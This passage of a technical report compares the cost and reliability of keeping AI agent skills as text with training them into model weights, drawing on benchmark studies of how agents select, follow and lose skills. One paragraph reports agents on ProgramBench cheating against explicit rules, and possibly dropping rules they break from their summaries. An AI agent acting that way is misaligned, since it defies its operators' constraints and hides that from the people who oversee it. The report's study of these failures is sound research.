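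If the price of cached reads falls after a company has paid for training, the training takes longer to pay for itself. On GPT-6 Astra, where a read costs $1.00 per million tokens, the skill costs $0.31 over a 50-call session, and $1,000 of training would pay for itself in 3,300 sessions. On GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, a read costs $0.40 per million tokens, and the same training would need 6,800 sessions. Prices can also rise. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of launches, reports that the introductory prices of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, including cache prices, double on December 1. The base model may also be withdrawn before the company breaks even, and the company would then have to train again.

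### The price of running a fine-tuned model

OpenAI has usually charged more to run a fine-tuned model than its base model, a difference the comparison so far has left out. In 2024, fine-tuned GPT-4o cost 1.5 times as much per token as the base model, and fine-tuned GPT-4o mini cost twice as much. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3.00 per million input tokens, compared with $2.00 for the base model.

If running the trained model costs k times the normal price, and the rest of the session normally costs B, the saving per session falls from C to C − (k − 1)·B. For the 50-call session on Opus 5.5, B is $1.03 and C is $0.074, so a surcharge of just over 7 per cent eliminates the saving. With k = 1.5, the company would lose $0.44 per session and never recover the training cost. Turning off caching wouldn't make the trained model worthwhile, because the surcharge would then apply to a session costing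 $7.30.

The surcharge was easier to justify for short tasks with long instructions. For example, a single call might contain 5,000 tokens of instructions and a 500-token claim, and produce 300 tokens of output. At 2024 prices, this call cost $0.0168 on GPT-4o without caching and $0.0105 with the instructions cached. On a fine-tuned GPT-4o that didn't need the instructions, it cost $0.0064, clearly less than with the cached prompt despite the surcharge.

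On GPT-6.2 Sol, the same claim with cached instructions costs $0.0045. A fine-tuned Sol, if OpenAI offered one at 1.5 times the price, would cost $0.006. The 5,000 tokens of cached instructions cost only $0.0005, and the fine-tuning surcharge on the 300 output tokens alone would be more than twice that. This kind of task used to be the textbook case for fine-tuning, but cheaper cache reads have made it less expensive to keep the instructions in the prompt.

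A company that fine-tunes an open model and runs it on its own servers avoids the surcharge, but it pays for the servers even when nobody is filing expenses.

### Training a cheaper model to do the work

Training makes much more economic sense when it lets the company replace an expensive model with a cheap one. Posit gave this reason for fine-tuning, and the price gap has widened since Haiku 4.5. Haiku 5.5 costs a fortieth as much as Opus 5.5 and an eightieth as much as Fable 5.2. Output gets no cache discount and accounts for $0.40 of the session on Opus 5.5, more than five times the cost of the skill.

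The table below shows the price of the same 50-call session on several models. It assumes each model needs the same number of calls and tokens, which favors the small models because weaker models often take more steps.

| Model and source of the skill | Cost per session |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 | $1.67 |
| Opus 5.5 with the skill file | $1.10 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol with the skill file | $0.55 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini | $0.44 |
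| Haiku 5.5 trained on the skill, at twice the normal price (hypothetical) | $0.07 |
| Haiku 5.5 with the skill file | $0.04 |

Replacing Opus 5.5 with a trained Haiku 5.5 would save about $1.03 per session, even at double Haiku's normal price. At 500 claims a month, the company would recover a $1,000 training cost in roughly two months (about 970 sessions) and a $10,000 cost in roughly a year and a half (about 9,700 sessions). The surcharge that made training Opus not worthwhile hardly matters here, because doubling Haiku's price adds only 3 cents per session.

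The models that OpenAI will still fine-tune compare poorly on price. A session on fine-tuned GPT-4.1 costs 50 per cent more than one on Opus 5.5, a much newer model, with the skill file. Fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini is cheaper than Opus and Sol but costs about twelve times as much as Haiku 5.5 with the file. This is partly because cached input costs 25 per cent of the normal price on both fine-tuned models, and an agent's input is mostly cached history. For the customers OpenAI was addressing, its own prices support its claim that prompting is now cheaper.

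The last row shows an alternative that is harder for training to beat. If Haiku 5.5 can process claims correctly with the file in context, the company gets nearly all of the saving without training anything. Fine-tuning Haiku would then save only the cost of the skill text, $0.003 per session, and at the ordinary serving price the company would need about 325,000 sessions to recover $1,000. The case for training a cheaper model therefore depends on the small model failing with the text in context and succeeding after training. The report later covers experiments on whether small models learn skills this way.

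Training now has a smaller gap to close between small and large models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) reports a score of 1,620 on GDPval-AA, a benchmark of knowledge work, against 735 for Haiku 4.5 and 1,840 for the larger Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6 Luna, priced the same as Haiku 5.5, scored 1,437. These are Anthropic's own figures for general office tasks, and a small model could still do badly on one company's form.

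Mistakes can easily cost more than tokens do. Suppose a clerk needs five minutes to find and fix a wrong claim, at a cost of $3. Suppose also that Opus 5.5 with the file gets 2 per cent of claims wrong, Haiku 5.5 with the file 20 per cent and a trained Haiku 5.5 5 per cent. These error rates are invented, but they show how the sums work:

- Opus 5.5 with the file costs $1.10 in tokens and $0.06 in corrections, or $1.16 per claim;
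- Haiku 5.5 with the file costs $0.04 and $0.60, or $0.64;
- the trained Haiku 5.5 costs $0.07 and $0.15, or $0.22.

Training now saves $0.42 per claim compared with the same small model reading the file, so the company recovers $1,000 after about 2,400 claims, or five months. The trained model costs 3 cents more per claim in tokens, so all of the saving comes from fewer corrections. If it got 19 per cent of claims wrong instead of 5, the doubled serving price would cancel the saving and the company would never recover the $1,000.

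The ranking changes when mistakes cost more. At $30 per wrong claim, the trained Haiku 5.5 costs $1.57, Opus 5.5 with the file costs $1.70 and Haiku 5.5 with the file costs $6.04. The trained model's advantage over Opus shrinks to 13 cents, and Opus would be cheaper if the trained model's error rate were one percentage point higher.

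## Loading skills only when a task needs them

The calculations so far assumed a company with one skill. A company that likes the format soon has dozens, for tasks such as supplier invoices, month-end reports and customer refunds, and most tasks need one or two. Progressive disclosure keeps the others out of the context window, but the model then has to identify when a task calls for a skill it hasn't loaded.

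### From a one-line description to a script

The model sees only a skill's name and description until it opens the skill. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation limits a description to 1,024 characters and requires it to state what the skill does and when to use it. The expense skill's description might read "Fills in the travel expense form. Use when an employee wants to claim hotel, meal or transport costs."

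The model reads these descriptions along with the rest of its prompt and decides whether to open SKILL.md, and later whether it also needs forms.md. No separate program compares the employee's request with the descriptions.

Anthropic has published two sets of sizes for these layers, one in its documentation and one in the January 2026 article *Building agents with Skills*.

| Layer | When it enters the context | Size in the documentation | Size in the January article |
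|---|---|---|---|
| Name and description | At the start of every session | About 100 tokens | About 50 tokens |
| SKILL.md | When the model opens the skill | Under 5,000 tokens | About 500 tokens |
| Reference files | When the model opens the file | None until then | 2,000 tokens or more |
| Scripts | Never, only their output | The output | No figure |

The tenfold gap for SKILL.md is probably the difference between an upper limit and a typical file. Real descriptions can be shorter than either figure. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) gave a model a list of about 1,000 skills, mostly from a public marketplace. The prompt came to 36,000 tokens, or about 36 per skill.

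### A hundred skills on Opus 5.5

Suppose the company installs 100 skills of 5,000 tokens each, and a task needs two of the skills and takes 50 calls. With Opus 5.5, writing a million tokens to the cache costs $5 and reading them costs $0.20.

Putting every skill in the prompt takes 500,000 tokens. Writing them to the cache once costs $2.50 and reading them 49 times costs $4.90, for a total of $7.40. With progressive disclosure, the descriptions take 10,000 tokens and the two opened skills take another 10,000. Assuming for simplicity that the model opens both skills at the start, the write costs $0.10 and the reads cost $0.20, for a total of $0.30.

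| What is in the context | Tokens | Share of a million-token window | Cost with caching | Cost without caching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 skills in full | 500,000 | 50% | $7.40 | $100.00 |
| 100 descriptions and two opened skills | 20,000 | 2% | $0.30 | $4.00 |

Progressive disclosure saves more than caching here, because even without caching it would cost less than loading the full library with caching. The rest of such a session costs $1.03, so the full library would make up almost nine tenths of the total cost.

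Both arrangements leave room for a 50-call task. If the history grows by 1,000 tokens per call, the window would fill after about 490 calls with the full library loaded, and after about 970 with the descriptions and two opened skills. Training all 100 skills into the weights would free the last 2 per cent of the window and save $0.30 per session. At $1,000 per skill, the company would recover the training cost after about 340,000 sessions.

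Descriptions become a problem in much larger libraries. A thousand of them, at 100 tokens each, would cost $1.48 over the same session, more than all the other work, and 10,000 would fill the window. Some harnesses therefore limit the space descriptions can take. According to *The 2% Ceiling* (2026), a blog post about Codex, Codex limits skill names, descriptions and file paths to 2 per cent of the window and shortens descriptions that don't fit. In a million-token window, that leaves room for about 200 descriptions of 100 tokens.

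These limits can disable a skill without anyone noticing. In *The Skills My Agent Could Not See*, a Claude Code user with 84 installed skills reports that the model received only the names of five, although their files contained good descriptions. That left the model almost nothing to match a request against, and the software gave no warning.

### Skills the model never opens

Liu and colleagues ran the most detailed test of how library size affects a model's choice of skills. They took 82 tasks from SkillsBench, a benchmark that supplies the skills each task needs, and installed those skills alongside a growing number of irrelevant ones. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted every task three times in each condition.

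| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills the model opened | Runs in which it opened none | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

Even with no irrelevant skills installed, the models failed to open about a quarter of the skills they needed. They did worst on tasks that needed several skills. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, they opened 38 per cent of the needed skills on single-skill tasks and 15 per cent on tasks that needed four or more.

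Task success fell more slowly because a capable model can often manage without the skill, so a company that looks only at results can easily miss the failure. The slower decline is less reassuring for the expense form than for a general programming task, because even a very capable model can't work out on its own that this company wants a second approver above €1,000.

Stronger models also opened fewer of the skills they needed as the library grew. On 37 of the tasks, adding 1,000 skills cut the share of needed skills opened from 81 to 31 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, from 77 to 43 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 76 to 49 per cent for GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the drop may be smaller for them.

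Some evidence points to improvement in small libraries. *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 177 tasks built around 79 real skills. In Claude Code, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill on 97 per cent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 on 94 per cent, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 each did so on only 32 per cent. The harness also mattered. In Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 65 per cent and GLM-5.1 reached 71 per cent.

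Han and colleagues also varied the library from one skill to 30. Most of the performance loss came between one and ten skills, especially for weaker models, and performance then stayed nearly flat. Liu and colleagues saw their largest losses beyond ten skills, so a good score with 30 skills doesn't reliably predict performance with several hundred.

### Wrong skills and needless ones

Models opened the wrong skill much less often than they opened none. In Liu and colleagues' test, they opened a skill the task didn't need in 2.3 per cent of runs overall and 7.2 per cent with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed. They typically opened a near-duplicate, such as "pdf-reader" instead of "pdf". Han and colleagues also found few wrong choices, mostly involving skills with broad descriptions, such as test-driven development and software architecture.

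Both groups picked their irrelevant skills at random, which probably makes confusion look rarer than it would be inside one company. A finance department may have separate skills for travel expenses, card statements and supplier invoices, and all three descriptions will mention receipts. According to an article reposted by O'Reilly, a technology publisher, skills with similar descriptions start to trigger interchangeably in flat lists of 80 or more, though the article gives no error rate.

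An earlier experiment, *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), found far worse selection. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini chose the right skill more than 90 per cent of the time from up to 20 skills, but only about 20 per cent of the time from 200. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, reports a much smaller decline for the same paper, to 64 per cent accuracy at 256 skills. The paper's own figures deserve more trust, but both models are old. When Liu and colleagues asked newer models to pick skills from the list without doing the task, GLM-5 named 82.5 per cent of the needed skills with 1,000 irrelevant ones present.

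The strongest models also opened skills they didn't need. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that were related to a skill's subject but didn't require its procedure, and tried them on six models. Claude Opus and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the unnecessary openings, often when asked for documents about a topic the skill covered. If an employee asks for a summary of last year's travel spending, the model might also load the expense procedure. Those 5,000 extra tokens would cost at most 7 cents on Opus 5.5 over 50 calls, but they could steer the model toward the wrong kind of output.

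### Why a longer list gets in the way

GLM-5 named 82.5 per cent of the needed skills when it only had to choose them, but opened just 20.9 per cent while working on the task. Liu and colleagues investigated the difference on ten tasks. With 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, the three models opened 18.6 per cent of the needed skills. When the researchers replaced the irrelevant entries with blank placeholders of about the same length, the share rose to 63.9 per cent, not far below the 73.5 per cent the models reached without the extra skills.

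The prompt was about as long in both conditions, so length alone could not have caused most of the loss. Blanking only the descriptions did nearly as well (63.3 per cent) as blanking everything, while blanking only the names reached 43.7 per cent. Each partial version ran only once per task and model, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

The researchers think each description works as a conditional instruction ("open this if the task involves spreadsheets") that the model has to keep track of while it works. Telling the model to plan its use of skills first raised the share of skills it opened to 44.6 per cent. In one such run, GLM-5 planned to load three skills for a cruise-control task, opened one, and failed. A larger context window would hold more descriptions but wouldn't make them less distracting, and caching doesn't change the model's behavior, so neither addresses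 this weakness.

### Four ways to help the model choose

Improving skill descriptions takes little effort. Anthropic tells skill writers to avoid vague ones such as "Helps with documents". Han and colleagues found that skills with abstract names, such as "tdd", benefited most when the harness loaded their text automatically, which suggests that models had been overlooking them. But however clear the expense skill's description is, the model still has to pick it out from 999 others. Removing skills may help more. Atlassian, a maker of workplace software, recommends fewer than five per agent, according to O'Reilly's article.

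A search step narrows the list before work begins. Liu and colleagues compared three versions, each of which passed at most five skills to the working model:

- A model reads the full list of descriptions and chooses.
- A program turns the task and each description into an embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, and picks the skills whose vectors are closest to the task's.
- In the hybrid version, a model writes several search queries for different parts of the task, a program retrieves candidates by embedding, and a model chooses among them.

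The table gives the share of needed skills that the working model then opened.

| Method | 100 irrelevant skills | 1,000 | 10,000 | Median delay at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search step | 53.3% | 27.4% | Not run | None |
| Model reads the full list | 73.0% | 62.0% | Not run | 19 seconds |
| Embedding search | 69.3% | 58.6% | 48.5% | Not reported |
| Hybrid | 70.5% | 67.1% | 55.2% | 41 seconds |

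With 1,000 irrelevant skills, the hybrid search raised task success from 38.6 to 52.8 per cent, slightly above the 51.6 per cent the models reached with no irrelevant skills and no search. It also cut the input per run from 1.95 million tokens to about 540,000. On Opus 5.5, one call to select skills from 100,000 tokens of descriptions would cost about 2 cents if the list were already cached and 50 cents if it weren't. Keeping the list in context for 50 calls would cost $1.48.

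The search makes mistakes that the working model can't correct. Tasks needed 2.5 skills on average, but when 1,000 irrelevant skills were also available, the selected sets contained only 1.8 to 2.0 of the needed ones. A skill that becomes necessary halfway through the task may no longer be on the list. Liu and colleagues propose repeating the selection during the task, but they didn't test this.

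Other researchers organize the library as a tree, so that the model chooses a broad area such as finance and then a skill within it. O'Reilly's article describes AgentSkillOS, a system that did this with 200 to more than 200,000 skills and beat a flat list by a margin that widened as the library grew. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* also lists graph-based retrieval and reranking on the full skill text, but cautions that these methods have not been compared in the same harness.

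The company can also put essential information where the model always sees it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* tested this with documentation for Next.js, Vercel's web framework. AGENTS.md is a project file that the harness includes in every prompt.

| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| A documentation skill | 53% |
| The skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 79% |
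| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent never opened the skill in 56 per cent of cases. With the added instruction, it opened the skill more than 95 per cent of the time. When Vercel told the agent "You MUST invoke the skill", it tended to miss details of the project, but it did better when told to explore the project first.

Vercel ran this test on its own framework and names neither the model nor the number of tasks. The test doesn't show that the full text has to be in the prompt, because the index mostly listed files for the agent to open. At 8 kilobytes, perhaps 2,000 tokens, the index would add about 3 cents to a 50-call session on Opus 5.5. A hundred such indexes would add about $3 and bring back the long list that caused the trouble, so the approach suits a few subjects that come up in nearly every task. The expense company could put the €40 and €1,000 rules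 in the skill's description, which would add a few dozen tokens.

If a person names the skill, the model doesn't have to choose one. In Claude Code, users can load a skill by typing a slash and its name, according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*. This helps only users who know the skill exists. When work arrives by a fixed route, the harness can name the skill instead. For example, a program that receives every expense claim could load the expense skill each time. Han and colleagues tested the equivalent in Codex by putting the full skill text in the initial instructions. The models that had most often overlooked skills gained most, while those that already found them gained almost nothing.

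### Whether a trained skill avoids the problem

Training a skill into the weights removes the step at which models fail most often, which is opening the skill file they need. A model with the expense rules in its weights has no file to open, and it no longer needs a description of that skill, which could distract it from the others. In the placeholder experiment, hiding irrelevant descriptions made the models far more likely to open the skills they needed, so moving some skills into the weights could help models open the ones that remain as text. This is a guess, because none of these routing experiments included a model with skills trained into its weights.

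Fine-tuning doesn't remove the need to recognize an expense claim. Jiang and colleagues write that a policy without a condition for when it applies "cannot self-select". If the skill is in an adapter, an operator or a program has to decide when to attach it, which is the same search step with adapters instead of files. If the skill is in the main weights, the model decides while generating its answer, and it might fail to apply the €40 rule to a claim that arrives as a casual email, or apply it to a subsidiary with a different limit.

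These mistakes are harder to diagnose than an unopened file. A log shows whether the agent opened SKILL.md, and Liu and colleagues used such records to count missed skills. When a trained model leaves out the second approver, the finance officer can't tell from the log whether the model failed to recognize the claim or never learned the rule.

Selection errors are also a weak reason to train a skill into the weights. A training run takes hundreds or thousands of sessions to recover its cost, even when it allows the use of a cheaper model. Tasks that common usually arrive by a route the harness can recognize, so the harness can load the skill every time. The skills most likely to go unopened are the rarely used ones in a large library, and few of those would be used enough to recover the cost of training.

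## How reliably models follow skills in their context

An agent that has opened the right file can still misapply it. It has to work out which instructions apply to the case at hand and keep following them until the task ends. Much of the evidence on this comes from SkillsBench, a benchmark that also supplied the tasks for Liu and colleagues' test of skill selection.

### The same tasks with and without skills

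In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 87 tasks from eight fields, with and without skills that people had written for each task. Most of the tasks would take a specialist one to four hours. The latest version covers 18 combinations of model and harness. Each combination attempted every task three times with skills and three times without, for a total of 9,396 runs. A fixed test program judges each run, which passes only if it meets every check.

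To keep the skills from giving away answers, each one must apply to a whole class of tasks, and an automatic audit rejects any that contain a task's file names, constants or expected outputs. The task description never mentions the skills, so the agent has to notice them from their descriptions, as it would in practice.

With curated skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent, and all 18 combinations improved. The paper's first version reported lower averages, 24.3 per cent without skills and 40.6 per cent with them, but nearly the same gain.

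| Model | Harness | No skills | Curated skills | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenHands | 45.7% | 54.1% | 8.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | OpenHands | 33.4% | 54.0% | 20.6 |
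| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | OpenHands | 29.7% | 53.0% | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | OpenHands | 26.9% | 50.1% | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | OpenHands | 41.1% | 48.2% | 7.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OpenHands | 33.5% | 47.2% | 13.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | OpenHands | 27.5% | 44.7% | 17.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | OpenHands | 22.8% | 41.7% | 18.8 |
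| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenHands | 29.9% | 41.4% | 11.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | OpenHands | 18.1% | 34.9% | 16.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 |

How much a model gains from the same skill text depends on the harness. Opus 4.7 gained 18 points in Claude Code and 11 in OpenHands, an open-source harness. The results in the table are mixed for a company that hopes a cheap model will be good enough with the skill in its context. MiniMax M2.7 with skills slightly outscored GLM 5.1 without them, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest model in the test, gained almost nothing.

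Gains also depended on the field.

| Field | Gain in points | Curated skills | No skills | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 70.8% | 42.0% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 47.4% | 23.3% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 48.4% | 29.5% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 39.6% | 23.9% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 33.3% | 19.1% | 9 |
| Office work | 12.6 | 53.0% | 40.5% | 14 |
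| Software engineering | 11.6 | 49.2% | 37.6% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 55.4% | 45.7% | 8 |

Li and colleagues think skills help most where the training data contains little of the procedure. In one finance task, agents had to analyze hedge funds' filings with the US securities regulator. No model succeeded without the skill, which explains where to find the filings and how to compare them across quarters. With the skill, 68.5 per cent of runs passed. The expense form is similar.

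Half the runs failed even with good skills, only partly because models didn't open the skill files. GPT-5.5 in Codex opened the task's skill in 99 per cent of runs but still failed a third of them. Averaged over the 18 combinations, runs that opened a skill passed about 55 per cent of the time, only four points above the overall pass rate.

Some of the 45 per cent of runs that failed may have followed the skill, because the tasks are hard and an agent can follow every instruction and still get a number wrong. SkillsBench doesn't record which instructions a model broke. The settings also limit the window to 8,000 tokens and drop the oldest turns, so in some long runs the skill may have left the context before the agent finished.

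The average gain is probably higher than a typical company would see, because reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, and the skills came from the best quarter of those available. They averaged 10.1 out of 12 for quality, against 6.2 for public skills in general.

### When a skill makes things worse

On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skills than without. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or 4 of the 54 runs in each condition, so chance could explain any single case. Li and colleagues compared the records of paired runs and found recurring causes. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure when a simple one would have been enough. Others led the model away from a better approach it would have chosen by itself, or to a specialized program it couldn't debug.

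*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) reports that agents on a benchmark of long tasks scored 0.370 with skills that a program had developed from earlier runs and 0.417 without them. Fewer than half the agents read a skill. Among those that did, one stopped improving its work after passing the skill's checks, and another produced every file the skill specified but left out parts of what the task required.

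Skill length also seems to matter. In SkillsBench, tasks with compact or standard-length skills gained 19 to 21.5 points, tasks with detailed ones 14.5, and tasks with the longest ones 0.7. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, while tasks with four or more gained 10. However, these groups contain different tasks, and only five tasks had the longest skills. Isolating the effect of length would require comparing short and long skills written for the same task.

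### Why agents' own skills fell short

If a model could write its own skills, a company would save the expert's time. Li and colleagues tried this with three of the combinations. In one session, the agent studied the task without solving it and wrote a skill using Anthropic's skill-writing instructions. In a fresh session, the agent then attempted the task with only that skill available.

| Model and harness | No skills | Skills the agent wrote | Curated skills |
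|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with skills they had written themselves than with no skills, but bad writing was only one reason. In ten of the twelve Codex and Gemini runs that the researchers examined, the agent never mentioned the new skill, so its content can't have affected the result. In Claude Code, writing the skill sometimes used up effort that the task needed. When agents did use their own skills, they also followed the mistakes in them. One skill assumed that a 3D scan was in millimeters and applied a conversion that put the computed mass off by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill for that task warns against the same assumption. Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimeter reading as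 well, which weakens this example.

A model that writes a skill before trying the task can only write down what it already knows. It may organize that knowledge better, but it can't supply the facts that made the human-written skills useful. Feedback from attempting the task can supply some of those facts.

### Improving the text by trial and error

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used such feedback to optimize skills. An agent runs a task with the current skill, reads the record of what went wrong, writes one or two revised versions and has them scored. A separate reviewer, which hasn't seen the first agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that make no substantive change or that agents never open. After at most four revisions, the agent picks one. The instructions for this process are also a skill, which the agent had improved beforehand by the same method.

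The researchers tested the results in October 2026 on 83 SkillsBench tasks. They used GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheapest current models, in Codex, with five attempts per task.

| Skill | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the agent before the task | 42.9% |
| Human-curated | 56.4% |
| Optimized, without first improving the optimizer's instructions | 55.9% |
| Optimized, full method | 60.7% |

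Optimized skills also beat the human-curated ones when the researchers switched the model to GPT-5.6 Luna (66.5 against 61.2 per cent) or the harness to OpenCode (56.9 against 53.3 per cent). These pass rates are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because Tao and colleagues count a run as passed if it earns any reward.

The gain was uneven, and the fields closest to the expense form benefited little or not at all. In office work, GPT-6 Luna passed 68.6 per cent of runs without a skill and 70 per cent with either kind of skill. In finance, human-curated skills raised the pass rate from 28.9 to 37.8 per cent, while optimized ones lowered it to 26.7. Some tasks could be solved only with human-curated skills, which worked at least 40 per cent of the time. On those tasks, optimized skills reached 29.2 per cent. Trial and error apparently recovers some, but not all, of what an expert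 would have written down.

Cost matters as much as scores in choosing between text and weights. Optimizing one skill took about 8.7 million input tokens, most of them read from cache, and 66,000 output tokens. At GPT-6 Luna's prices, that comes to about 20 cents, including a share of the cost of improving the optimizer. A training run costs hundreds or thousands of dollars. Before paying for one, a company whose skill file performs poorly can have an agent rewrite it overnight, provided the company has an automatic way to score claims. The finance officer can still read the rewritten file.

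### Text the model has and doesn't use

Receiving a text isn't the same as using it. Because attention weights add up to 1, more weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose the key of "€40" gets a score of 10 from the query of a €62 dinner, and each of N other tokens scores 0. The rule's weight is then

w = e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + N)

The correct rule's attention weight, w, falls from 0.52 with 20,000 other tokens in the context to 0.04 with 500,000. Similar material is a separate problem, because an outdated policy in the context that says "€30" and also scores 10 takes as much weight as the correct rule at any length. These numbers only illustrate the tendency, since a real model has many attention heads in dozens of layers and training can sharpen the scores.

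Researchers have documented how long inputs affect older models. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper, found that models use information in the middle of a long input less than information at either end. In 2025 the database company Chroma called the loss of accuracy as inputs grow "context rot", which happens even when everything relevant is present. *Slipstream* (2026), a paper on compaction, cites reported losses of 13.9 to 85 per cent. That wide range suggests the loss depends heavily on the model and the task.

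Evidence from 2026 suggests that irrelevant content does more damage than length. When Liu and colleagues replaced irrelevant skill descriptions with blank text of the same length, most of the damage disappeared. *Lifelong Context Adaptation through Bidirectional Memory-Skill Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast on 100 tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. An agent succeeded on 75 per cent of tasks with relevant notes and skills in its context, and on 58 per cent with randomly chosen ones of about the same total length. The test had no third group that received no notes, so it can't show how much of the gap came from the relevant material helping and how much from the random material hurting.

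Context length alone seems to do little harm to recent models on some kinds of work. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) let agents accumulate between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens before compacting. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have windows of about a million tokens, scored about the same at every setting. However, longer contexts also meant fewer compactions, so the benefit of keeping more detail could have offset a loss from length. The experiment stopped well short of a full window.

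Models also have trouble following many rules at once. In IFScale, a 2025 test that gave models up to 500 instructions at a time, the best model followed 68 per cent of them when given all 500. *@skills* (2026), a proposal for loading instructions on demand, still relies on that figure, although newer models have since replaced the ones tested. How GPT-6.2 Astra or Opus 5.5 would do with 500 instructions is an open question.

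Few skills contain 500 rules, but small failure rates add up even with far fewer. If a model follows each rule with probability q, independently of the others, it follows all k rules with probability qᵏ. At 99 per cent per rule, an expense claim subject to 10 rules is fully correct 90 per cent of the time, and one subject to 30 rules 74 per cent of the time. Moving checks into a script reduces k. For example, a script can verify that every item above €40 has a receipt, so the model only has to run it.

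Instructions can also conflict. The expense file requires a second approver above €1,000, but the employee writes that her manager has already agreed over the phone. A well-written skill covers this case, but many skills don't, so the model has to guess which instruction takes priority. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) examined how agents used skills in a sample drawn from 8,135 runs. Its list of failures includes agents that opened a skill but used it only superficially and agents that followed one without adapting it to the case, and a better context window would not fix either problem.

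### A skill that the agent read hours ago

If each call adds 1,000 tokens of history, a skill that the agent opens at the start of a 50-call claim is about 50,000 tokens back by the end, a small part of a million-token window. Length becomes a problem if the agent handles one claim after another in the same session. Salle and colleagues put the usual threshold for compaction at 90 to 95 per cent of the window, which this agent would reach at around the eighteenth claim. *Slipstream* describes systems that compact much earlier to avoid context rot.

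Salle and colleagues measured what happens to rules at that point. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild an existing program from scratch under three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear once, in the first message. After compaction, they remain in the context only if the model repeats them in its summary, and the model is explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist.

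The first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules. The average rose to 1.93 by the tenth compaction and 2.65 by the thirtieth. The loss grows because the model writes each summary from the one before, and nothing restores a missing rule. Averaged over all compactions, GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 rules, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51.

To see whether this happens with real users, the researchers extracted 269 constraints from 44 recorded coding sessions in which compaction occurred. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost 6 per cent of the descriptions of what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions on how to work and 37 per cent of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without these rules. By this pattern, a summary of the expense agent's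 day would keep the amounts and the form fields but lose the rule about the second approver.

The loss barely shows in benchmark scores, because agents in these tests keep their work in files and can reread it after compaction. The two models with million-token windows scored the same whether they compacted once or more than a dozen times. The exception was GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a 400,000-token window, on PaperBench, a test of reproducing machine-learning papers. Its score fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when it compacted early.

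On ProgramBench, cheating began before the first compaction, so the experiment doesn't show that agents break rules because they have lost them. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may instead lead a model to leave it out of a summary, since the model has little reason to repeat a rule it is already breaking. Their figures therefore describe what remains in the context, which is only a precondition for following it.

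### What the harness puts back

Unlike an instruction typed into a chat, a written skill is still on disk after compaction, so a harness can load it again. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reinserts the text of skills that the agent has used, but shortens long ones and drops the oldest if there are too many. The limits are 5,000 tokens per skill and 25,000 in total, according to claudefa.st, an independent guide to Claude Code.

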